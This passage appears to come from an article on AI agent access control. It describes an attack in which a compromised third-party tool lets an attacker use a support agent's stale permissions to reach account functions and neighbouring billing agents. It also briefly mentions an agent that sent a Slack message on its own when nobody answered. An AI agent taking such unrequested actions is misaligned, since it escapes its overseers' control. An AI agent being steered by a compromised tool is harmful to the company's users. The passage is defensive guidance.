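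**Access needs another review when an agent's tools or model change.** Help Net Security reports that Immuta, which builds its agents on an internal platform, reviews them before publication and requires approval for each new integration. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company connects a third-party scheduling tool to an agent that sorts support tickets, without checking the tool's privileges. An attacker compromises the tool. Because the agent still relies on permission checks from when it started, the attacker can reach account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

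OpenAI's checklist calls for reassessment when an agent gains new tools, data, autonomy or execution environments. Anthropic's experience suggests that companies should also reassess when the model changes, which the checklist doesn't mention. A full manual review of every new model would be slow and could delay upgrades, leaving agents on models that resist attacks less well. It would be quicker to run the old and new models automatically on the same staged attacks and past tasks, and involve a reviewer only if the new model calls different tools, contacts other agents or attempts actions that the controls block. If Anthropic had replayed an old incident in which nobody answered, it might have seen the agent try to send the Slack message before it did so for real.
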